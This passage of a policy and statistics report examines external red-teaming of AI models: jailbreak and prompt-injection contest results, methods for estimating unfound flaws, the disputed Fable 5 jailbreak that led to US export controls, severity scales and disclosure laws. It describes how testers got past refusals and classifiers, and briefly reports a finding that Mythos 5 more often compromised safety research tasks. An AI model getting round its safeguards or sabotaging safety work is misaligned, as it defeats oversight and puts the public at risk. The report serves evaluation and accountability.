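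Finding a working attack took far more effort than reusing one. The organisers selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts were enough to break nearly all of them on most models. Once somebody finds a widely effective method, the discovery rate rises sharply for everyone who learns of it, which violates the discovery curve's assumption of constant rates.

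The second competition provides the most detailed evidence on returns. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) plots each model's successful attacks against the number of attempts. The lines are roughly straight, so the ten-thousandth attempt was about as likely to succeed as the thousandth. This seems to contradict the discovery curve, which should flatten.

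Counting successes and flaws separately resolves the contradiction. About 1,700 of 19,600 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the reported results covered only 37 scenarios, and contestants broke all of them. Most of those 1,700 successes must therefore have repeated a failure that someone had already caused. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept attacks that differed by a few words. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and arguably represents a single flaw. A plot of distinct flaws might have flattened early, but readers cannot tell from a developer's count of "8,648 successful attacks".

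Several of the lines also became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that contestants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. If so, a test that ended at 3,000 attempts would have overstated these models' robustness, and the organisers could not have known this from the results up to that point.

The headcount of 464 is misleading as well, because the 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. That works out to roughly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for everyone else. Four of the five most widely effective groups of attacks, including the one with 63, each came from a single person. In each case, the person might have had a rare insight or simply have worked much longer than the others, and the published figures don't show which.

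The third competition, reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, lasted a week and allowed each contestant only one successful attack per scenario against each model. This rule is an improvement because contestants couldn't inflate the results by repeating the same attack. It also makes the number of successes in a scenario equal to the number of people who broke it, which is close to what the Good–Turing estimate requires. However, the card gives only success rates, without the number of contestants, their hours or how many of them broke each scenario.

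### Experts and crowds

Very little evidence directly compares experts with a crowd. Experts did break a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had survived a large bounty, but they used automated tools, so their skill may not be the only reason they succeeded.

Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that when the company's first competition opened in September 2024, contestants broke some open models within minutes. They needed many hours to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but usually succeeded within about a day. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom a recruiter of security experts probably wouldn't have picked. Attacking AI agents now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that fewer people are able and willing to do it, although the wider community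 still has about 15,000 members.

Fredrikson runs a company that sells this kind of testing, but the account is plausible and partly goes against the company's commercial interest. It suggests that testers now need more preparation. Giving twenty newcomers five hours each may have been a good way to test a chatbot in 2024, but could be a poor way to test a well-defended agent today. The lawyer's success is still a reason to keep some places open to outsiders.

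A developer could settle much of this by splitting 800 hours equally between two groups, one of 80 members of the public and one of four specialists. It would give both groups the same model and access, then compare the distinct flaws each group found. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

### What developers would have to log

Most of these estimates need the same few records: when each finding occurred, who made it, and which flaw it revealed, including flaws that somebody had already reported. Here is an invented log from a test in which three people worked a combined 100 hours:

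| Tester-hours so far | Tester | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 1 |
| 5 | B | 1 |
| 9 | A | 2 |
| 20 | C | 1 |
| 34 | B | 3 |
| 60 | C | 2 |
| 88 | A | 4 |
| 95 | C | 3 |

New flaws appeared after 2, 9, 34 and 88 hours, so the gaps between them were growing. Only flaw 4 appears just once among the eight reports, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new flaw is one in eight. Tester A found three flaws and tester B found two, with one in common, which gives a capture–recapture estimate of six flaws in total. Eight reports are far too few for a reliable answer, but all three calculations suggest that another 100 hours could still find a new flaw.

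If the developer kept only the first report of each flaw, half of the rows would disappear. The four remaining times would be enough to plot the discovery curve, but not to calculate either of the other estimates. Bug bounties encourage this loss of data when they pay only the first person to report a flaw, because later finders have little reason to report it. Paying a small sum for independent duplicates would fix this, provided the developer checked that testers weren't passing their findings to friends.

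The log also needs a rule for deciding when two attacks reveal the same flaw. For example, 100 successful attacks might all be slight variations on five methods. If each wording counts as a separate flaw, every flaw appears once and the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. If each method counts as one flaw and contestants used each of them many times, the estimate is zero. The developer should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results. Yi (2026), in *Good—Turing for neighborhoods*, proves that a version of the estimate that accepts near-duplicates has worst-case errors of the same order as the version that requires exact matches. The proof also requires a rule fixed in advance, and it covers only values already in the sample, so it doesn't yet solve the problem for unseen flaws.

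Developers would also have to record the hours of testers who found nothing, just as an estimate of time to break has to include the teams that never succeeded. Each entry should include the model version, because a fix removes a flaw that later testers might otherwise have found again. Testers should note any methods they took from one another or from a common source, so that an analyst can tell whether two teams found the same flaws because few are left or because they looked in the same places.

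## What a test without serious findings says about the released model

Good–Turing and capture–recapture estimates are both calculated from flaws that testers have found. A team that finds no universal jailbreaks has no duplicates or overlaps to count, but it can still work out how common such jailbreaks could be by using a statistical shortcut called the rule of three.

### The rule of three

Suppose a team finds serious flaws at a constant average rate of *r* per tester-hour. As on the discovery curve, its chance of finding none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). The rule picks out the rate at which that chance is 5%:

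e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at which they find them is about 3 per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours on average. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6 per 1,000 hours.

The figure is a ceiling, and the true rate could be anywhere between zero and that figure. The rule works only when testers found nothing. In the public contest before the launch of Fable 5, participants found two task-specific jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours, so the ceiling for that kind of failure is about 6.3 per 1,000 hours.

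Readers mostly want to know about attackers after the release. The ceiling applies to those attackers only if an hour of their work is comparable to an hour of the testers' work. This requires the same target, attackers similar to the testers, the same tools and the same definition of success.

### Why the hours are rarely comparable

The system tested often differs from the one people use. Contestants spent those 1,000 hours on Claude Opus 4.8, not on Fable 5. The private contest on Fable 5 may have taken as little as 20 hours, and 20 hours without a jailbreak give a ceiling of 150 per 1,000 hours, or about one every seven hours. Developers also keep adjusting safeguards after release, so a ceiling may no longer apply a month after it was calculated.

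The attackers also change after release. If professionals work 20 times as fast as the average contestant, a ceiling of 3 breaks per 1,000 hours for contestants becomes 60 for professionals, or about one every 17 hours. Some skilled people may never join a test before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes complaints about bounties that require non-disclosure agreements, including one from a person who was interested in the subject but thought that signing was a lot to ask. It also cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, and no developer would knowingly recruit them as testers.

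Real attackers may have better tools than the testers. The Fable 5 contestants had no API access, while paying customers did after the launch. A new attack method can also raise the rate overnight, even if the developer has changed nothing.

Finally, people define a successful attack differently. A developer may count only universal jailbreaks before release, while the public may count any forbidden answer afterwards. Contestants also have to report a jailbreak to win a prize, but criminals have good reason to keep theirs secret, so a month without reported jailbreaks after release is weaker evidence that the model is hard to jailbreak than the same result during testing.

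### More attackers and more months

Even if all the conditions held, a low rate per hour could still produce many breaks. Suppose the true rate is one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, 30 times lower than the ceiling from a 1,000-hour test that found none. Suppose also that 400 people each spend ten hours a month attacking the released model.

| Hours of attacks after release | Average number of breaks at the ceiling | Chance of at least one break at the true rate |
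|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (about a week) | 3 | 10% |
| 4,000 (one month) | 12 | 33% |
| 24,000 (six months) | 72 | 91% |
| 48,000 (one year) | 144 | 99% |

In this example, the test before release had a 90% chance of finding nothing, and somebody will very probably break the model within six months. The most likely outcome is therefore a clean test followed by a break, even with competent testers and an honest developer. Four hundred attackers is a modest assumption. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and even among 200 million people, 400 attackers would be one person in 500,000.

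A developer would need 72,000 clean hours, or 36 people working full-time for a year, to lower the ceiling to one break per 24,000 hours. It makes more sense to assume that someone will eventually break the model and to prepare for that. Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks. For Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attacks, although it acknowledged that this policy had a real downside with customers.

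### Fable 5 after its launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the first public claim of a bypass followed almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It conceded that people can get past the refusals of nearly any language model, but said this does not disable the separate classifiers. SecurityWeek cites no independent check of either account.

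A finding by researchers at Amazon had far greater consequences. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After US officials learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control order on 12 June. The order required the company to get a licence before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

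Officials presented the problem as serious. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Administration officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

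The two sides also disagreed about how Anthropic had responded. In a Politico quote repeated by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had demanded that the company withdraw the model within 90 minutes but had given no details. The source also said the company had never refused to fix a problem. Freifeld and Shepardson's source close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

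Anthropic argued that the finding was narrow and not universal. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and the company said Amazon's method had reached only into this "safety margin". Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it understood officials had received just one potential jailbreak.

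Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but helped repair the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass of the guardrails. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

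Her reading deserves weight because she had seen the evidence, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years arguing against broad export controls on security tools. Her description also leaves room for disagreement. Fable 5 did help with work closely related to a request it had just refused, so the researchers literally got around a safeguard, even if it was blocking something harmless.

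Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it had. Anthropic agrees that the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but doesn't say how many more.

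### Narrow findings and a clean result

The clean result and the Amazon finding concerned different kinds of failure. Before the launch, testers looked for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one. Amazon's researchers got the model to help with one kind of task, which doesn't show that a universal jailbreak exists. The clean result also wasn't evidence that narrow jailbreaks were rare, and testers had already found several before the release. Someone who had read the whole system card would have expected more of them, though Amazon's finding might have surprised a reader who saw only "no universal jailbreak".

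The officials' stronger claim is that a workaround opened the model's full cyber abilities. That would effectively be a universal jailbreak, found within days of the launch, that the testers had missed. No evidence for this claim is public. Moussouris's account suggests it is wrong, and so does the government's decision to lift the controls after Anthropic had repaired one narrow problem, though officials may have had other reasons. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US institute, CAISI, also tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Much of the public evidence has therefore come through Anthropic, and outsiders can't check what the other five companies found.

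Anthropic's statement on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak is true under the company's definition of the term, but it is weaker than it sounds because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three days. Once the model came back with a new classifier, any later findings would be about a different target.

### Grading severity

A count of jailbreaks means little if each one could have produced anything from a harmless answer to a complete cyberattack. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels: none or "informational" (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic describes each level as several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low ones.

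To reach a level, an assessor scores the jailbreak on Anthropic's four criteria, which the draft calls axes, and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** over the tools attackers already have. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
- **Breadth** of targets and tasks. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization**. A technique scores high if someone who already knows it needs little effort or skill to use it in an attack.
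- **Discoverability**. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if no repair is possible in the near term, but may not lower it. This prevents a developer from getting the level lowered afterwards, but not from scoring the axes too low in the first place.

On this scale, the two sides disagree about the capability gain in the Amazon finding. If other models could do everything that Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the technique unlocked abilities that no other public model had, it would score high on capability gain and probably on breadth. Independent assessors could test this by giving the same code to other models, as Anthropic did.

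Because the scale measures gain against whatever else is available, severity also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe at that time, but today it would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it also means that a jailbreak of one company's model is rated less severe once a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards, even though attackers can do just as much harm with the jailbreak.

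CNAS proposes four different axes and wants CAISI and the National Security Agency, not developers, to run the process for assessing jailbreaks.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth, within cyber | Universality, within or across domains |
| Does it work in long conversations and agentic tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
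| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How many people could use it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| What is the result? | A level from 0 to 4 | No single score |

The CNAS proposal has the advantage of a separate axis for long tasks. UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single answers within hours but took days to extend the jailbreak to agentic tasks. An assessor using Anthropic's draft would have to fit that difference into breadth or capability gain. Anthropic's single level is easier to put in a table or a rule. The two proposals overlap so much that a developer could publish both the level and the scores on all five qualities.

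Severity labels also affect how people should read a clean result. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. If "critical" means CJS-4, the statement would also be true of a model with a dozen high-severity jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft scale but warn that developers grade their own jailbreaks, often by unpublished rules. They add that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release, and has seen this from the testers' side.

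### Comparisons across models

No systematic study seems to have compared the results of external red-teaming before release with what people found afterwards, across many models, so it is an open question whether a test without serious findings predicts a safer release. The data are hard to get, partly because many bounty agreements forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, even those the developer has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish the frequency, severity and repair time of jailbreaks for each model, which would supply half of the data for the comparison.

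The nearest thing to that half comes from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for generative AI that tries its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, gives the number that worked on three Claude models. Anthropic's automated attacker had produced results for the same models in the tests it published with Fable 5:

| Model | Tasks completed by Anthropic's automated attacker | 0DIN jailbreaks that worked |
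|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57% | 91 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5% | 11, before the suspension cut testing short |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, with a small improvement followed by a very large one. This is weak evidence that tests before release predict later findings, since two random rankings of three models would agree one time in six. Anthropic's test was also internal, so the match is not direct evidence about external red-teaming. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the severity of the jailbreaks, and wrongly says that Pliny the Liberator's claim caused the export order. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

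Other findings after release are harder to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. They don't compare this result with what testers had reported about those four models before release.

A proper comparison could take 20 or 30 models and record how long each withstood outside experts before release and how many jailbreaks of high or critical severity people found in the first 90 days after release. It would also need an estimate of the hours people spent attacking each model in those 90 days. Otherwise, a popular model that thousands of people attacked would look weaker than an obscure one that nobody attacked.

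## What developers must publish and whether outsiders can check it

Developers already have much of the data needed to compare external red-teaming across models, but they have little legal duty to publish it. None of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to tell the public how many hours outsiders spent attacking a model, how many people took part or what access they had. The EU's rules require the most disclosure, but most of it goes to a regulator.

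### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online edition, dates the final version to 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it brings a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume that a developer who follows the Code also complies with the Act.

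The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the parts of the Code that matter here. A signatory has to write a Model Report on each new model and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time of release. On outside testing, the report must include:

- the access and other resources that external evaluators received, unless the evaluators send this information to the AI Office themselves
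- all results that help explain the model's systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to bring out the model's abilities
- any available reports by the external evaluators, and the developer's reasons for choosing them
- whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to release

The Code does not mention tester-hours or headcounts. It does include time and staffing among the resources that evaluators should receive, so a Model Report should at least give the length of the test. A developer could probably comply by writing that an outside team had 20 business days and considered its staffing adequate.

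The Code does require tests of safeguards to have a "breadth and depth appropriate" to how far the developer relies on those safeguards, and to include adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon and only its classifiers prevent this, the developer has to test the classifiers much harder than if the model knew little biology. The rule is sensible, but it gives no way to measure whether a test was deep enough.

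Signatories must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show the AI Office what a test looked like, but they are unlikely to reveal a rare failure. If a fraction *p* of the outputs are failures, the chance that five samples include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

Five random outputs have a 41% chance of including at least one failure if one output in ten is a failure, and about a 5% chance if one in a hundred is. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred outputs.

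Developers can submit the report up to 15 business days after release if they have already sent the AI Office a shorter interim version and the Office thinks they are acting in good faith. They must update the report when something seriously undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. Better testing methods are among the listed reasons for an update, so a powerful new way of attacking safeguards could trigger one even if the model had not changed.

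The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but it does not have to mention outside testers. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

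The Berlin think tank interface wanted the Code to require outside assessment unless a four-week search failed to find anyone qualified. The final text has a comparable exception but also exempts similarly safe models. The think tank also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Under the Code, developers themselves judge whether an evaluator is qualified and then explain their choice.

### California and New York

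The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer can put all this in its system card.

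The law does not define "extent". A developer could arguably comply by writing "two outside organisations tested the model before release", even if one of them spent only an afternoon on it. Large developers must also publish a general framework describing how they approach using third parties, but they don't have to use any.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only if the model contributes in particular ways, such as by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks count if the model carries them out "with no meaningful human oversight", so a jailbreak that helped a human hacker plan and direct an attack might fall outside the definition. If so, this part of the law would not require a developer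 to report a red-teaming exercise like the one for Claude Fable 5.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty. The rule could apply if a developer reported 1,000 hours of expert testing for biological weapons when the real figure was 100. It would be much harder to apply to the phrase "extensive external testing", because no set number of hours counts as "extensive". The rule may therefore encourage developers to publish vague descriptions instead of figures that someone could later challenge.

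Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group has a good point, since officials can't easily recognise a misleading summary if they have only the summary. SB 53's protections for employees who report violations are a partial remedy, because an employee has to know about the problem and be willing to come forward.

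New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act uses California's wording on transparency reports, including on the extent of third-party involvement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify their compliance. Neither state's final law includes an audit requirement, though California's AI policy working group had recommended one.

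### The federal testing framework

The federal government has agreed to test models but has not published how. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure models' cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and that this part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

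A government team given the full 30 days would have about 21 working days, enough to meet the EU's 20-day benchmark. However, the tests measure hacking ability, not safeguards.

The administration finished the framework by the start of August. A White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), and it had still not published the document on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of test tasks would let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the tasks classified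 and still publish how long its testers had and what kind of access they received.

Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, a Commerce Department centre that is apparently the successor to CAISI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. Cumulative Red-Team Hours gives a national institute the maximum independence weight because the institute does not work for the developer, but the formula has no term for political pressure, which could also influence what government testers examine or publish.

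| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US testing framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Who receives the information | AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | The public | The public | Unpublished |
| Tester-hours | Not specified, but time is a listed resource | Not required | Not required | Unpublished |
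| Number of testers | Not specified, but staffing is a listed resource | Not required | Not required | Unpublished |
| Access | Required | Not required | Not required | Unpublished |
| Findings | Results, plus evaluators' reports if available | Summary of risk assessments | Summary of risk assessments | Unpublished |

### A one-page record

Developers often publish more than the law requires. To see how much more, a reader could check each system card against a one-page record with 14 fields. The record covers many of the same subjects as Audit Cards and STREAM but adds details that matter for open-ended attacks. Two of the fields, who paid the testers and who could edit their text, depend mostly on contracts. The table below applies the other twelve to the outside safeguard tests described in two system cards from summer 2026.

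| Field | A complete answer | Claude Fable 5, June | GPT-5.6, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Exact model and safeguards, with any differences from the release | Given | Partial: safeguards changed between rounds |
| Dates | Each team's first and last day, and why it stopped | Partial: mostly lengths | Partial: "more than a month" |
| Access | What each team could see and change | Given for the public contest | Given |
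| Testers | Number of people and their record against other models | Partial: some firms named, no headcount for contests | Partial: four private organisations, no headcount |
| Hours | Total for each team and how it was counted | Partial: an estimate without a method | Absent for the four organisations |
| Attempts | Number, and what counts as one | Partial: numbers for the contests | Absent for OpenAI's automated search |
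| Tools | Software and automation available to testers | Partial: Claude Code in the public contest | Partial: manual and automated work |
| Tasks | Number, subject and difficulty | Partial: some examples | Partial: a public benchmark for one attack |
| Success test | The result that counts as a failure of the safeguards | Partial: "hold up" left undefined | Given for the automated search |
| Findings | Number at each level of severity | Partial: sorted by type of jailbreak | Partial: universal jailbreaks in every UK AISI round |
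| Fixes and retests | What changed and whether the attack still worked | Partial: one contractor adapted an old attack | Given for UK AISI's rounds |
| Not tested | Known gaps and their reasons | Partial: limits on contestants | Partial: similar attacks probably remain |

Anthropic gave more information about effort, and OpenAI gave more about access and repairs. Neither card includes the hours and headcounts a reader would need to calculate a time to break for every team.

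"Partial" is a generous mark, since it covers anything from one adjective to a page of detail. Developers could easily improve many of these answers, because they or their contractors must already have the information. For example, OpenAI knows when each private organisation first received access, and Anthropic knows how many accounts sent attempts in its contests.

Outsiders depend less on the developer's account of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, examine its internals and repeat a test on exactly the same file. But the "fixes and retests" part of the form is more worrying for these models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone can train a copy further to remove its refusals.

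OpenAI faced this problem with its open-weight gpt-oss models. In its post on external testing, OpenAI explains that it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Few outsiders had the computing and expertise to repeat this, so the company asked them to review its methods and results over several weeks. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Other developers could usefully do the same, because it shows readers where the outsiders disagreed. But the reviewers still had to rely on experiments that OpenAI had run itself, so they were checking its reasoning more than searching independently for flaws.

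### Reviews by Simula and the Future of Life Institute

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that system card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. The researchers found similar practices across the industry. They thought Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' models and about test answers that had leaked into training data, but criticised it for no longer disclosing some details about such leaks.

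Their most relevant criticism is about how results are presented. According to the analysis, UK AISI's tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in the card, but Simula's researchers thought it was played down beneath a reassuring headline. They noticed similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A factor of seven could mean a rise from 1% to 7% or from 0.1% to 0.7%, so readers need the underlying rates to judge how serious the decline is. Still, the example shows that a developer can publish an outside tester's finding in full and leave most readers with the wrong impression. A one-page record would help because findings would appear in the same place on every card, whether they were good or bad.

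The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less detail. Seven outside experts graded nine developers from A to F, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Three of the six indicators for the risk assessment grade involve outsiders: independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. The index also has a grade for information sharing.

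| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | D− |

The institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company works with various external testers, but its lead is too small to change its letter grade. The gap is larger between the top three companies and developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which are known for open-weight models. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all scored at least slightly better for sharing information than for assessing risk. For them, a better reporting form would achieve little unless they also did more testing.

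These grades are weak evidence of how deep any single test was. The experts chose their own weights, and a company with strong internal testing and weak external testing could still get a middling grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the cards for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 appeared. It is an advocacy group with its own views on AI policy, though the outside panel gave the grades.

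### Objections to publishing more

The most serious objection to a fuller record is that it could help attackers. A list of successful methods would, but most of the 14 fields contain nothing like that. Attackers gain very little from knowing that six people worked for 20 days in May. The sensitive fields are the tasks, the unrepaired findings and, less obviously, the list of what nobody tested. If a developer writes that no outsider tried attacks in a particular language or through uploaded images, attackers learn where to begin.

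Delaying publication of sensitive details is a good way to address some of this. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing. A developer could likewise publish the dates, people, hours and access when it releases a model, and hold back the sensitive fields until it has fixed the problems. But AI models go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so details published 90 days after the first release would have come out when customers were already moving to the next model. Details about a general weakness might also remain dangerous for much longer than 90 days.

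Developers also worry about trade secrets. Their case for secrecy is strongest for classifier thresholds, training data and unreleased products, none of which a reader needs to judge the amount of testing. It is weaker for hours and headcounts, which might reveal a company's testing budget but not how its safeguards work. California's law contains a useful compromise. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If the one-page record followed the same rule, a developer would write "withheld because the flaw is not yet fixed" instead of leaving a field empty, and readers could distinguish withheld information from work the developer never did.

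Another option is for developers to give the full version to a regulator, as in the EU. This protects secrets well, but the regulator needs enough skilled people to read what it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and they worried that its employees constantly faced urgent deadlines. The Code binds developers, not the AI Office, so it doesn't oblige the Office to tell the public whether a summary was fair. A private report can therefore make a model safer without giving customers more reason to trust the system card.

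Publishing ranges instead of exact figures would protect commercial details and keep developers from claiming more precision than their estimates have, but the ranges should be fairly narrow. In the earlier example of a model with 30 flaws, testers had an 18% chance of finding any given hard flaw in 100 hours and an 86% chance in 1,000. If a developer reported "100 to 1,000 hours", the chance could be anywhere between those two figures. A range of "100 to 200 hours" would be much more useful because it would narrow the chance to between 18% and 33%.

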